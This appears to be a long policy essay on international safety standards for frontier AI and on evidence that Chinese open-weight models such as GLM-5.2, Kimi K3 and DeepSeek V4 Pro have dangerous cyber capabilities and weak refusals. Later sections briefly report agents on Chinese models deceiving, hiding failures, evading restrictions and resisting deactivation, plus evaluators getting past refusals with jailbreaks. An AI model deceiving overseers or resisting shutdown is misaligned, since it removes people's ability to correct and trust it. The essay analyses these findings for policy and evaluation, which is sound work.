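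The Code is voluntary, but the AI Act behind it is binding. A company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements. For a model with systemic risk, Article 55 requires the company to evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

The Act presumes that a model is in this category if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A common way to estimate that number is to multiply the parameters active for each token (a word or piece of a word) by the number of training tokens, then by six. DeepSeek's technical report on V3, from December 2024, gives 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold. A model with 60 billion active parameters and 30 trillion tokens would come to 1.08 × 10²⁵, just over the threshold.

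The presumption therefore favours developers that train efficiently, as Chinese companies short of chips have had to do. A model below the threshold could still be dangerous, so the Act lets the Commission designate models on other grounds, including after a warning from its scientific panel. It also lets a company above the threshold argue that its model doesn't present systemic risk.

Article 2 of the EU AI Act covers any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a provider can do this by selling access or by putting the weights in a public repository for download. A Chinese provider of a model with systemic risk must also appoint a representative in the EU to keep its documents and deal with the AI Office.

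A developer can try to avoid the EU's rules by excluding Europe from its licence. Tencent has released some of its Hunyuan models under a licence that does not apply in the EU, Britain or South Korea. Under the Commission's guidelines, if a developer has clearly ruled out use in the EU and a company in Munich still builds the model into a product there, that company becomes responsible for the model. This protects European regulators' authority over the product, but an attacker would ignore the licence.

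### Open weights and enforcement in Europe

The Act exempts free and open-source models from some paperwork, unless they present systemic risk. The Code's safety chapter calls for safeguards that hold up against jailbreaks and retraining, given how the company plans to release the model. This standard is hard to meet with open weights because attackers can retrain them cheaply. A developer that couldn't meet it would have to show that the model was safe enough without those safeguards, or keep the weights private.

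The Code is more lenient about security. A company can stop protecting the weights against theft once it has published them, which makes sense. It also doesn't have to protect a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. The second exemption has the same drawback as DeepSeek's relative levels, because one reckless release could lower the security required for every weaker model.

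The Commission has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, require the provider to reduce the risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall the model from the EU market. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the EU market before August 2025 into compliance.

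These powers are much stronger against a paid service than against a downloadable model. The Commission could have GLM removed from European cloud platforms, but it couldn't recover copies from people's computers. And if Zhipu had few assets or customers in Europe, it might decide that a fine was tolerable.

The first list of signatories, from August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. No Chinese company was on the list.

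The frameworks of companies like Anthropic helped shape the Code, so a Chinese critic could fairly object that it is Western practice in another form. But neither Washington nor any single company controls the text. When Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, for example, its obligations under the Code didn't change.

### ISO, the G7 and the UN

China has already accepted ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023 on how organisations should manage AI. National standards bodies, including China's, take part in the committee that wrote it, and China adopted the text as a national standard in 2024. Chinese technology companies and Anthropic have obtained certificates under it.

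To be certified, a company has to assign responsibility for AI, assess risks and effects on people, choose controls, audit itself and correct what goes wrong. An outside auditor checks that it does so. The standard is voluntary and doesn't list dangerous capabilities, set a threshold or specify when a company must withhold a model. If another standard required biological testing, a certificate would help show that Zhipu has someone responsible for the tests, but not that GLM had passed them.

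The G7 countries went further on risks in their Hiroshima code of conduct of October 2023, telling developers to pay attention to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, offensive cyber capabilities and models that copy themselves. In February 2025 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, launched a reporting framework in which companies describe how they follow the code. The OECD publishes the answers, so outsiders can compare them.

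The reports are voluntary and have no pass mark. The first round, in April 2025, included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI but no Chinese developer. China had no part in the G7's negotiations, and the code's language about protecting democratic values may deter some Chinese companies. But a company can describe a biological test without endorsing the G7's politics, so a Chinese developer could answer the same technical questions on its own website.

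The World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation, favours putting the UN at the centre of AI governance, as does the Chinese foreign ministry. This would include the many countries that the G7 leaves out. But the proposal covers only who should make the rules, so developers can't test a model against it. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on governing it. The panel's reports are supposed to inform policy without prescribing it, so they could supply evidence for a safeguard standard but wouldn't be one.

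### China's new AI organisation

On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China had proposed a year earlier. The founders include China, Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos. According to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), the agreement commits the organisation to the purposes of the UN Charter and to making AI "beneficial, safe and fair".

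Those are aims for an organisation of states, and Xinhua's account of them mentions no dangerous-capability test, threshold or duty for developers. WAICO could later write a standard that includes these, and Beijing would then find it awkward to exempt Chinese companies. At the launch, Xi Jinping also called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and for AI to remain under human control. The Center for American Progress notes that some experts took his remarks as a sign that China might restrict open models if security problems arose.

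WAICO has a better claim than the G7 to speak for poorer countries. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said at WAICO's launch that "a handful of countries or a handful of companies" cannot govern AI (quoted in Xinhua, *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026). But Xiao reports that some in American policy circles see WAICO as China's response to Pax Silica, an American initiative on AI supply chains. A WAICO safeguard standard would probably face the same suspicion in Washington that an American one faces in Beijing.

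### What the US-China talks have produced

A standard that both Washington and Beijing enforced would cover most of the leading developers. The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Then the talks lapsed for two years. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that the talks didn't survive the change of American president mainly because generalist officials ran them, without institutions that could test frontier models or had authority over them.

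Trump and Xi agreed to restart the talks at their Beijing summit of 13–15 May 2026. Bessent said the aim was to stop powerful models spreading to "non-state actors", while the official Chinese announcement gave no details. The first session took place in September as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led it.

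Later that month, after Xi's visit to Washington, both governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI". Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence".

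The incident channel needs a threshold for when one government notifies the other, but that threshold would not tell a developer when to strengthen its safeguards. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, explained in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each country would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The governments would then have to agree on when to notify each other, for example when an AI agent breaks into computer systems in either country. By 17 November, the two governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

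Testing before release is also on the agenda. In a November speech, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026) described this as an exchange of testing norms, which sounds slightly firmer. Neither report mentions capability thresholds or a duty to withhold a dangerous model. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, an opinion article for the Chinese outlet Caixin, Abiri (2026) points out that incident warnings only help after something has gone wrong. He wants the governments to discuss next what developers must do before releasing a powerful system.

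Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. The Chinese account was more general. Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), said Xi called for the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. A rule about military operations also wouldn't determine whether Moonshot can publish a model.

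The two sides set the next session of the dialogue for 27 November, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. The statements about testing and incident warnings all came before that date.

### Would a common standard be too weak?

Critics can object that the existing texts avoid the hardest decision, which is where to set the thresholds. The EU Code requires thresholds but lets companies choose them, and the others don't require any. Supporters can reply that agreement on the hazards and the tests has to come first, and that this agreement is fairly advanced. The EU Code, DeepSeek's policy and China's AI Safety Governance Framework all cover weapons, cyberattack and loss of control, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory has drafted red lines that negotiators could start from. Xiao thinks the two countries could also converge on evaluation methods, pre-deployment testing, risk classification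 and responsible release, and suggests a joint technical group that meets regularly.

An international standard is a reasonable plan, but negotiations may stall before anyone agrees on numerical thresholds. The EU had legal power over its own market and didn't need Beijing's consent, yet it still let companies set the thresholds.

Any agreement may also set the lowest standard both governments can accept. So far they have agreed on general principles about nuclear weapons and military operations, and on a way to warn each other. VOA reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks the limited results of the September summit may already be close to the most the relationship allows. The Center for American Progress cites a Reuters report that Washington had suggested asking American and Chinese laboratories to "police themselves" against AI-linked cyberattacks.

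Even a low standard would require more than some companies do now. In June 2026, a rule that every frontier developer must publish a safety framework would have added a requirement for Zhipu, Alibaba, DeepSeek and France's Mistral. The EU and American states could still demand more.

Companies might treat the common standard as all they owe. A weak international standard could protect them the way the official noise limit protected average employers in the British hearing-loss case. Drafters could reduce this risk by stating in the agreement that compliance doesn't excuse a developer from acting on risks it knows about.

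The EU Code is stronger than anything Washington and Beijing are likely to agree on soon, but it applies to Chinese companies only through the European market, which some may leave. Beijing could copy the Code's safety chapter into a TC260 standard without recognising any European authority, much as it adopted ISO/IEC 42001. Until it does, graders and buyers can use the Code as an international benchmark, but it won't cover every Chinese release.

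### Who would check

No international body can enter a laboratory in Beijing or San Francisco and test an unreleased model. National inspectors are weak too. Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both China and the United States, where the people who know how to evaluate models are not the officials with the power to act on the results.

In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has more expertise than any other government body in evaluating frontier models. But it can't block a release, and developers work with it voluntarily. The June 2026 executive order encourages them to give the government up to 30 days of access before release, mainly for classified cyber tests. That month, officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publishing its evaluations. In China, several ministries and security agencies have an interest in frontier risks, but none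 is clearly in charge of evaluating them.

Secrecy also complicates an international standard. America's nuclear security agency and national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks in a top-secret environment since April 2024. That shows governments can test for the most sensitive dangers, but the US government won't share those tests with China. Each country might have to run its own tests and share only the conclusions, which the other would need some reason to believe.

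Aviation offers a partial precedent. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well national authorities supervise aviation, without inspecting every aircraft itself. An AI body could similarly check whether the Chinese and American regulators have qualified evaluators, test models before release and act on bad results. It could also give both regulators the same harmless practice model and compare their findings.

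An international standard would still leave room for cheating, and it can't work until both countries have a competent regulator to audit. But the other benchmarks require competent regulators too. If nobody in China can test Zhipu's models for biological misuse, a Chinese rule on the subject would be as hard to enforce as an international one.

### A common minimum and a common best practice

People who call for an international standard may want a minimum that every developer must meet, or a shared account of best practice. A minimum has to be clear enough for a regulator to punish a company that misses it. An account of best practice can be more ambitious and can change as soon as someone finds a better method.

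Bessent's proposed exchange on best practice would be useful. American and Chinese experts could use it to compare biological tests, but it would not oblige xAI or Zhipu to run any. A government would still have to decide which tests were compulsory.

A plausible minimum for a highly capable model would require its developer to:

- test it for help with biological, chemical and cyber attacks, and for loss of control, before releasing the service or the weights
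- run those tests without any filters that users could remove
- state in advance which results would stop the release
- show the results to a qualified body outside the company before release
- report serious incidents to its own government.

Most of the five requirements are already in the EU Code, or close to what it contains. DeepSeek promises much of this in its policy, but it would have fallen short with V4 Pro because the outside test results came after release. Chinese regulators could add all five requirements to the filing process if they extended that process to models released only as downloads.

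The minimum leaves out the design of classifiers, the exact level of security for model weights and the best way to remove dangerous knowledge from training data. Those methods change too quickly for a treaty, and some don't suit open-weight models. A technical group could keep a public record of which methods work and what they cost.

Under the British approach, a developer that met the minimum still couldn't ignore that account. If the group showed that removing certain biological data cost little and made a model much less useful to an attacker, Zhipu and OpenAI would both have to remove that data or explain why the cost was grossly disproportionate to the risk.

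## Whether Chinese models carry the risks and whether Chinese rules reduce them

Zhipu could reasonably object to such a demand if its models were too weak to help an attacker, or if the tests they already pass in China made them safe. Evaluators in Britain, the United States and China have gathered evidence on both points, though far more of it concerns hacking than biology.

### How far Chinese models trail

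In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first comparison of open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports AISI's tests of two Chinese models, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

AISI gave each model 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. Someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security could typically do 18 of them, and eight normally require at least ten years' experience. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best models of February. V4 Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which came out five months earlier.

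Real attacks take many steps, so AISI also gave each model ten attempts at a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the attack. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the leading models at hacking even when it was new.

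AISI summarises these results as a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for open models released between January and September 2025. The summary fits GLM-5.2 better than V4 Pro, whose lag on the simulated network must have been more than seven months. AISI gives the network results less weight because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. AISI also can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't sustain a long plan.

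CAISI, the US government's testing centre, reached similar figures by a different method. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gives each model an ability score and each task a difficulty score, and assumes that the chance of success depends only on the difference between the two. A 400-point lead multiplies the odds of success by ten, so if GLM-5.2 had an even chance of solving a task, a model 400 points ahead would solve it about 91% of the time. CAISI then compared GLM-5.2's score with those of earlier American models. In a separate evaluation published on 1 May, CAISI (2026) put V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier overall.

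| Chinese model | Evaluator | Ability measured | Similar American model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Short cyber tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Simulated network attack | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Cyber | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Overall | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI | Short cyber tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
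| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | Overall | Not given | About 8 months |

A short lag can mean a large difference in ability. In April 2026, between the releases of Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. GLM-5.2 had caught up with the frontier from just before those jumps. CAISI also used ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into working attacks and gives credit for partial progress. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, GPT-5.5 40.7% and Mythos Preview 57.2%.

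AISI cautioned that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat the April jumps. Open models may already have done so in part. According to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, the US government later estimated that GLM-5.3, released in August, was also around four months behind. That would put it roughly level with the leading models of April.

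GLM-5.2 almost matched the American models in scientific knowledge. On graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, CAISI scored it at 91.4%, compared with 90.9% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 95.5% for GPT-5.5. AISI is therefore right to warn against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its cyber results. A model that is four months behind in hacking could be more or less than four months behind in biology.

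### An attacker needs only one success

The British and American government institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 and published the results on 23 July, four days before its weights were due for release. In their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome in the test. The leading models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

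On the simulated company network, K3 reached step 17 on average. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the leading American models averaged 28.5. But K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems without human help once someone has given it access and told it to proceed.

The average understates the danger if an attacker can keep trying. If K3's true success rate is one in ten and attempts are independent, an attacker has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten attempts and an 88% chance in twenty. The one-in-ten figure is very uncertain because it comes from a single success in ten runs. The true rate could plausibly be below 1% or above 40%.

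Chinese models also make repeated attempts cheap. AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, a full run on the network costs about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. An attacker could run V4 Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. The extra runs would help only if V4 Pro sometimes failed by chance. If it lacks a skill that one of the steps requires, it will probably fail all 70 times.

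Real networks are in some ways harder to attack than the simulated one, which has no defenders watching it, doesn't penalise a model for setting off alarms, and always contains a route to the target. But AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them, as a determined attacker might.

Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) described hackers discussing GLM-5.2 on online forums soon after its release, which is some evidence that criminals are interested in the model. The forum posts don't show that anyone has used it successfully in a serious attack, or that an attacker would have failed without it.

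### Are frontier safeguards due?

A model's abilities and the safeguards they require matter more than the lag. In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind strengthened their protections against biological misuse as a precaution. CAISI found GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which came out in December 2025. If a model's ability to help with biology roughly tracks its general ability, GLM-5.2 has reached the level at which the three companies acted.

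Much of the argument depends on that assumption. Exam questions measure knowledge, but making a pathogen also takes practical laboratory skill. CAISI's separate biology test measured whether a model answered sensitive questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct. The nonprofit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 on biological tasks and found it only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. This result supports the assumption, but the test didn't measure what a novice could do with the model's help.

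Chinese researchers had raised the same concern a year earlier. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory found that none of the Chinese and foreign models it tested had crossed a red line, or even the yellow line for cyber offence. But for biological and chemical risks, it couldn't rule out that most of the models were in the yellow zone, where its framework calls for stronger safeguards. It said a firmer conclusion would require more detailed assessments.

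The reassuring result on hacking is out of date because the laboratory obtained it before any of the models discussed here came out. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) updated the laboratory's work in February with more complex cyber scenarios. It also covered persuasion, strategic deception, AI research without human control, and self-replication, but not biology, so the laboratory's 2025 concern about biology remained open.

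None of this proves that a Chinese model would help anyone cause mass harm, but no published test rules out such help from GLM-5.2 or K3. The Western developers acted without waiting for proof, and by their reasoning both models should have protections against biological misuse. Anyone who requires positive evidence of danger first will reach the opposite conclusion, but should then explain why Anthropic was wrong to act in 2025.

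The open weights strengthen the case for caution, because a wrong guess costs more when the developer can't correct it later.

The case for the strictest cyber safeguards is weaker. K3 couldn't turn any of 41 known flaws into a complete attack, so it seems well short of OpenAI's Critical level, which involves finding and exploiting unknown ones. Its success on a weakly defended network suggests less demanding measures are warranted, such as testing before release and a considered decision about whether to release the weights.

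AISI presents the lag as time for defenders to prepare. Defenders can use the leading closed models to find and fix flaws before a similar model becomes available without the same safeguards. Four months may be enough for a large bank, but a hospital that takes a year to update its software would be exposed.

### What Chinese models refuse

Zhipu, Moonshot and DeepSeek all offer AI services to the Chinese public, so the content-control rules apply to those services. If following the rules also protected against catastrophic misuse, the companies' models should resist requests for help with cyberattacks and biological weapons.

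The evidence on GLM-5.2 is mixed. CAISI wrote 30 requests for help with hacking, each with an openly malicious purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI used publicly known jailbreaks. The most effective jailbreak tended to make its answers less detailed. CAISI also gave it ten ExploitBench tasks that involved writing attack code over as many as 300 messages, with no stated harmful purpose, and it never refused.

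GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, but much more often than the American models, and its answers contained more relevant detail than theirs. CAISI has published these results mainly as charts and keeps the questions private, so outsiders can't judge how dangerous a typical answer would be.

GLM-5.2 refused none of the biological or offensive cyber tasks that SaferAI gave it, whereas Claude Opus 4.7 did refuse. This looks worse than the other evaluation's result, but the two are compatible because the biological tasks were "dual-use", meaning that a legitimate scientist might also need the answers. GLM-5.2 seems fairly good at recognising requests that sound criminal but poor at recognising dangerous ones that sound like ordinary technical work.

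Other Chinese models behaved similarly. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from developing exploits or attacking the simulated network. V4 Pro occasionally refused one of AISI's short tasks, but AISI easily got past these refusals. AISI wrote that safeguards had done little to hinder its tests of recent open models.

The content-control rules may help explain the pattern. They require a model to refuse questions about subversion, separatism and similar subjects, which a company can train it to recognise by their wording. A model writing attack code might never produce any text covered by the official list. But nobody has tested this explanation directly. Zhipu may also have decided that refusing such work would drive away security professionals, who often need to write an exploit to show that a flaw is serious. Hugging Face chose Zhipu's GLM-5.2 in July partly because it was less restricted.

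An older evaluation shows more clearly that a model can reflect the official political line and still be easy to misuse. In 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models did. But when CAISI used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

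The national standard that took effect in November 2025 may have contributed to the better results of Zhipu's GLM-5.2 in 2026, but the comparison with DeepSeek can't establish this because CAISI tested different models from different companies. GLM-5.2 also resisted every publicly known attack in which someone hides instructions in an email or document to take over an AI agent. The content tests don't measure that ability, so Zhipu must have had some other reason to work on it.

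### Tests by Chinese institutions

Evidence from inside China is more useful here because readers could dismiss CAISI's findings as politically motivated. When CAISI published the 2025 evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called DeepSeek's models "adversary AI" and said the report showed that American AI "dominates". AISI's involvement makes the K3 results harder to dismiss, though Britain is an American ally.

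CAICT, a state body with good reason to support Chinese developers, found that most of the coding models it tested lacked sufficient safeguards against cyber misuse. Foreign evaluators found much the same weakness. CAICT has since extended its safety benchmark, so regulators could build on that work if they wanted to add cyber misuse to the filing.

Concordia AI tracks these risks over time through its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. The platform gives each model a capability score for what it can do in a dangerous field and a safety score for how well it resists misuse or behaves in tests, then combines the two into a risk index. Both scores matter because a weak model that answers every harmful question may be less dangerous than a highly capable one that usually refuses.

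A developer can halve the share of safety tests its models fail without lowering the risk, because the models may become more capable at the same time. Suppose a simplified risk index multiplies a model's capability by the share of safety tests it fails. A model with a capability of 40 that fails half the tests scores 20. Its successor, with a capability of 80, fails a quarter of the tests and also scores 20.

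In early 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse had improved while safety against loss of control had stagnated. No binding Chinese rule requires tests for biological or cyber misuse, so the improvement is some evidence that developers do some safety work without a regulator's order. With progress this uneven, an average across all risks could mislead, since a company could raise its overall score by improving refusals while its agents became no easier to control.

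The content tests couldn't detect that problem, because they only examine a model's replies. Testing whether an agent accepts being shut down, or honestly reports that it has failed, requires observing what it does over a long task. In September, Reuters counted at least 20 studies and evaluations documenting deception, hidden failures or attempts to get around restrictions by agents running on Chinese models, according to The Straits Times. Concordia AI's evaluation of V4 Pro found that the model had got past attempts to deactivate it. Reuters found no evidence that any of these agents had escaped its operator's control the way OpenAI's did in July.

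### The limits of these comparisons

CAISI ran the Chinese models from downloaded weights with no extra filters, but it tested the American models' safeguards as customers encounter them, including any classifiers. Some of the difference in refusals therefore presumably comes from the American companies' filters rather than from how they trained their models.

For an open-weight model this is still a fair test, because an attacker can run the bare model too. But it does not show that Zhipu has no filters on its own service. SaferAI's study used Zhipu's public interface, where Zhipu could have blocked a request or an answer, and GLM-5.2 refused nothing there either. Zhipu's service for foreigners may differ from the one it filed in China, so a defender of the content-control rules could argue that neither study tested the filed product.

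Refusal is also only one of several safeguards, and a weak one for open-weight models. Even if GLM-5.2 had refused all of SaferAI's tasks, people who downloaded it could have removed the refusals. CAISI says its results therefore only show how easily someone can misuse the model through prompts alone. Refusing every harmful request would mostly protect against people who lack the skill or patience to alter the model or find an altered version.

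Refusals are a problem for American companies too. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro...* (Ma, 2026) compared American and Chinese models and found that all of them did well on standard safety benchmarks but were weak when testers tried to defeat their safeguards. A Western developer with excellent scores on a published question bank would therefore have shown about as little about its models' resistance to attack as a Chinese developer that had passed its filing.

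Capability scores can also mislead. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes a test by the security firm Irregular of whether GLM-5.3 could find flaws planted in open-source code. Irregular found that the model's memory of the original code had contributed to about 80% of the successful runs it examined. A model that remembers the original can spot what has changed, but this would help much less with a company's private software. Irregular has seen the same behaviour in closed models, so it may inflate scores for both GLM-5.3 and closed models without much changing the gap between them.

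### What would change the conclusion

Published tests give fairly strong evidence that passing China's content tests doesn't ensure a model will refuse to help with a cyberattack, and there is no good reason to expect the content tests to be a better safeguard in biology. The evidence is weaker on whether Chinese models could contribute to a catastrophe.

A controlled trial would provide the most useful new evidence on how dangerous these models are. Researchers could give one group of novices GLM-5.2 and another only a search engine, then compare how well they did on harmless laboratory tasks that require the same skills as dangerous ones. If the two groups did equally well, the case for biological safeguards on models at that level would be much weaker, for Anthropic as well as Zhipu. If the GLM-5.2 group did much better, it would mean that Zhipu had already published a model it should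 have kept private.

Tests of K3's successors could soon settle whether Chinese models are capable enough at hacking to need frontier safeguards. If a Chinese open-weight model reliably completed the simulated attack with active defenders on the network, it would be hard to argue that the model was too weak to need them. Evidence that defenders had fixed most of the relevant flaws during the four-month lag would weaken the case for these safeguards, because the same model would then do less damage.

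To test the content-control rules fairly, an evaluator would need to run SaferAI's and CAISI's tasks in Chinese on the filed services, with Zhipu's and DeepSeek's filters switched on. If those services blocked the dangerous requests, the rules might reduce risk more than the published studies suggest, at least for models that stay on a company's servers. Regulators could also compare companies' filing scores with their results on misuse tests. If the companies that scored best on the 31 official risks also had the models most resistant to biological and cyber misuse, work on the official risks would seem to help prevent misuse too. CAICT already tests Chinese models for misuse, and the Cyberspace Administration holds the filing reports, so the two could make this comparison without foreign help.

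## Who may set the yardstick and whether Chinese developers can meet it

Zhipu could accept every published test result and still say that foreigners have no right to set its safeguards, or that it can't afford the safeguards Anthropic uses. These objections need separate answers, because a safeguard may be cheap and sensible even if the competitor asking for it has no authority over Zhipu.

### Rules written by competitors

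States make the rules for companies on their territory and have to deal with the results. No American company or official has that relationship with a developer in Beijing. Anthropic and OpenAI also compete with Zhipu for customers, so they would gain from rules that are expensive for Zhipu to follow.

Chinese experts also criticize America's own record. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, by a participant in unofficial U.S.-China talks, reports that some experts ask why the United States presents itself as the leader on AI safety when it has no basic federal framework for AI. Others say a government truly worried about frontier AI would restrain its own companies first. Some also say Washington tends to negotiate limits when its technological lead is small and turn to pressure when the lead is large.

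American participants reply that California has SB 53, and that federal consumer-protection and communications rules already apply to AI. This rebuts the claim that America has no regulation, but doesn't address the complaint about Washington. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for American laboratories to pace their work so that safeguards could keep up, the Trump administration and Beijing both rejected the idea. The Chinese state newspaper China Daily called it a "self-serving bid for profit". In Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, the analyst Kendra Schaefer argues that China takes AI risk seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem.

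RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that on 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department imposed export controls that blocked foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Chinese officials had earlier sought access to Mythos without success, according to a contributor to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* (2026). If Washington withholds its closed models from foreigners and also wants Chinese companies to stop publishing open ones, other countries could end up with neither. A fair benchmark would also require something of the American side in return, such as prompt warnings to foreign defenders about the software flaws its models find.

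These are good reasons for American officials not to give Zhipu orders, but not for a grader to give Zhipu credit for tests it hasn't run or for a buyer to stop asking about them. The point about competitors is mostly a reason to look more closely at what each rule does. A test of whether GLM helps a novice make a pathogen is worth having no matter who proposed it. A ban on open weights deserves more suspicion, because it would remove a free alternative to products that American companies sell.

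Even on open weights, though, companies don't split strictly by country. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* reports that Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Amazon and Meta were among more than a hundred companies that signed an open letter supporting open weights, while Anthropic didn't sign.

The most practical Chinese worry is about inspection. Geopolitechs reports that some experts fear joint evaluations could become a way to collect intelligence on Chinese developers. The developers would probably refuse any inspection that exposed training data, weights and code, but a promise that nobody can check may mean little. This is a good objection to American inspectors in Zhipu's offices, but it doesn't apply to the Shanghai AI Laboratory or Concordia AI, which could run the same tests.

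### People who agreed to neither country's rules

The sovereignty argument rests on a state's responsibility for the people its rules affect. But if a published model helped someone start an epidemic, most of the victims would probably live outside the country that approved the release. Someone in Lima has no vote in Beijing or California and no say in Anthropic's thresholds. The same ChinaFile contributor who described China's failed attempt to get access to Mythos writes that citizens worldwide have little room to shape these decisions. The sovereignty argument therefore doesn't justify treating either Beijing's approval or Anthropic's own judgement as enough for everyone else.

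Like Tencent, MiniMax has excluded some markets from an open-weight licence. Its licence for H3, a video model from July 2026, bars use in the United States, the EU, Britain and South Korea without the company's approval. The company cited uncertain regulation, according to AI Under Heaven's *MiniMax Just Locked Out the West*. If a developer used those terms to release a model that could help people make pathogens, Europeans would still face the risk without getting the model's benefits.

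Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, has a different answer for people outside the leading laboratories. In an internal memo from July 2026, he wrote that frontier AI should stay open to everyone, that real security comes from broad participation, sharing and oversight, and that technological barriers are a poor substitute. *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI* (Popa, 2026) covers the memo.

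Tang is partly right. CAISI could test GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights without Zhipu's permission, and Hugging Face could use the model to investigate a break-in. Outsiders can do much less with a closed model. But this kind of oversight begins after release, when it is too late to withhold the model if it tests badly. Tang's argument would be stronger if Zhipu gave outside evaluators the weights a month before releasing them publicly.

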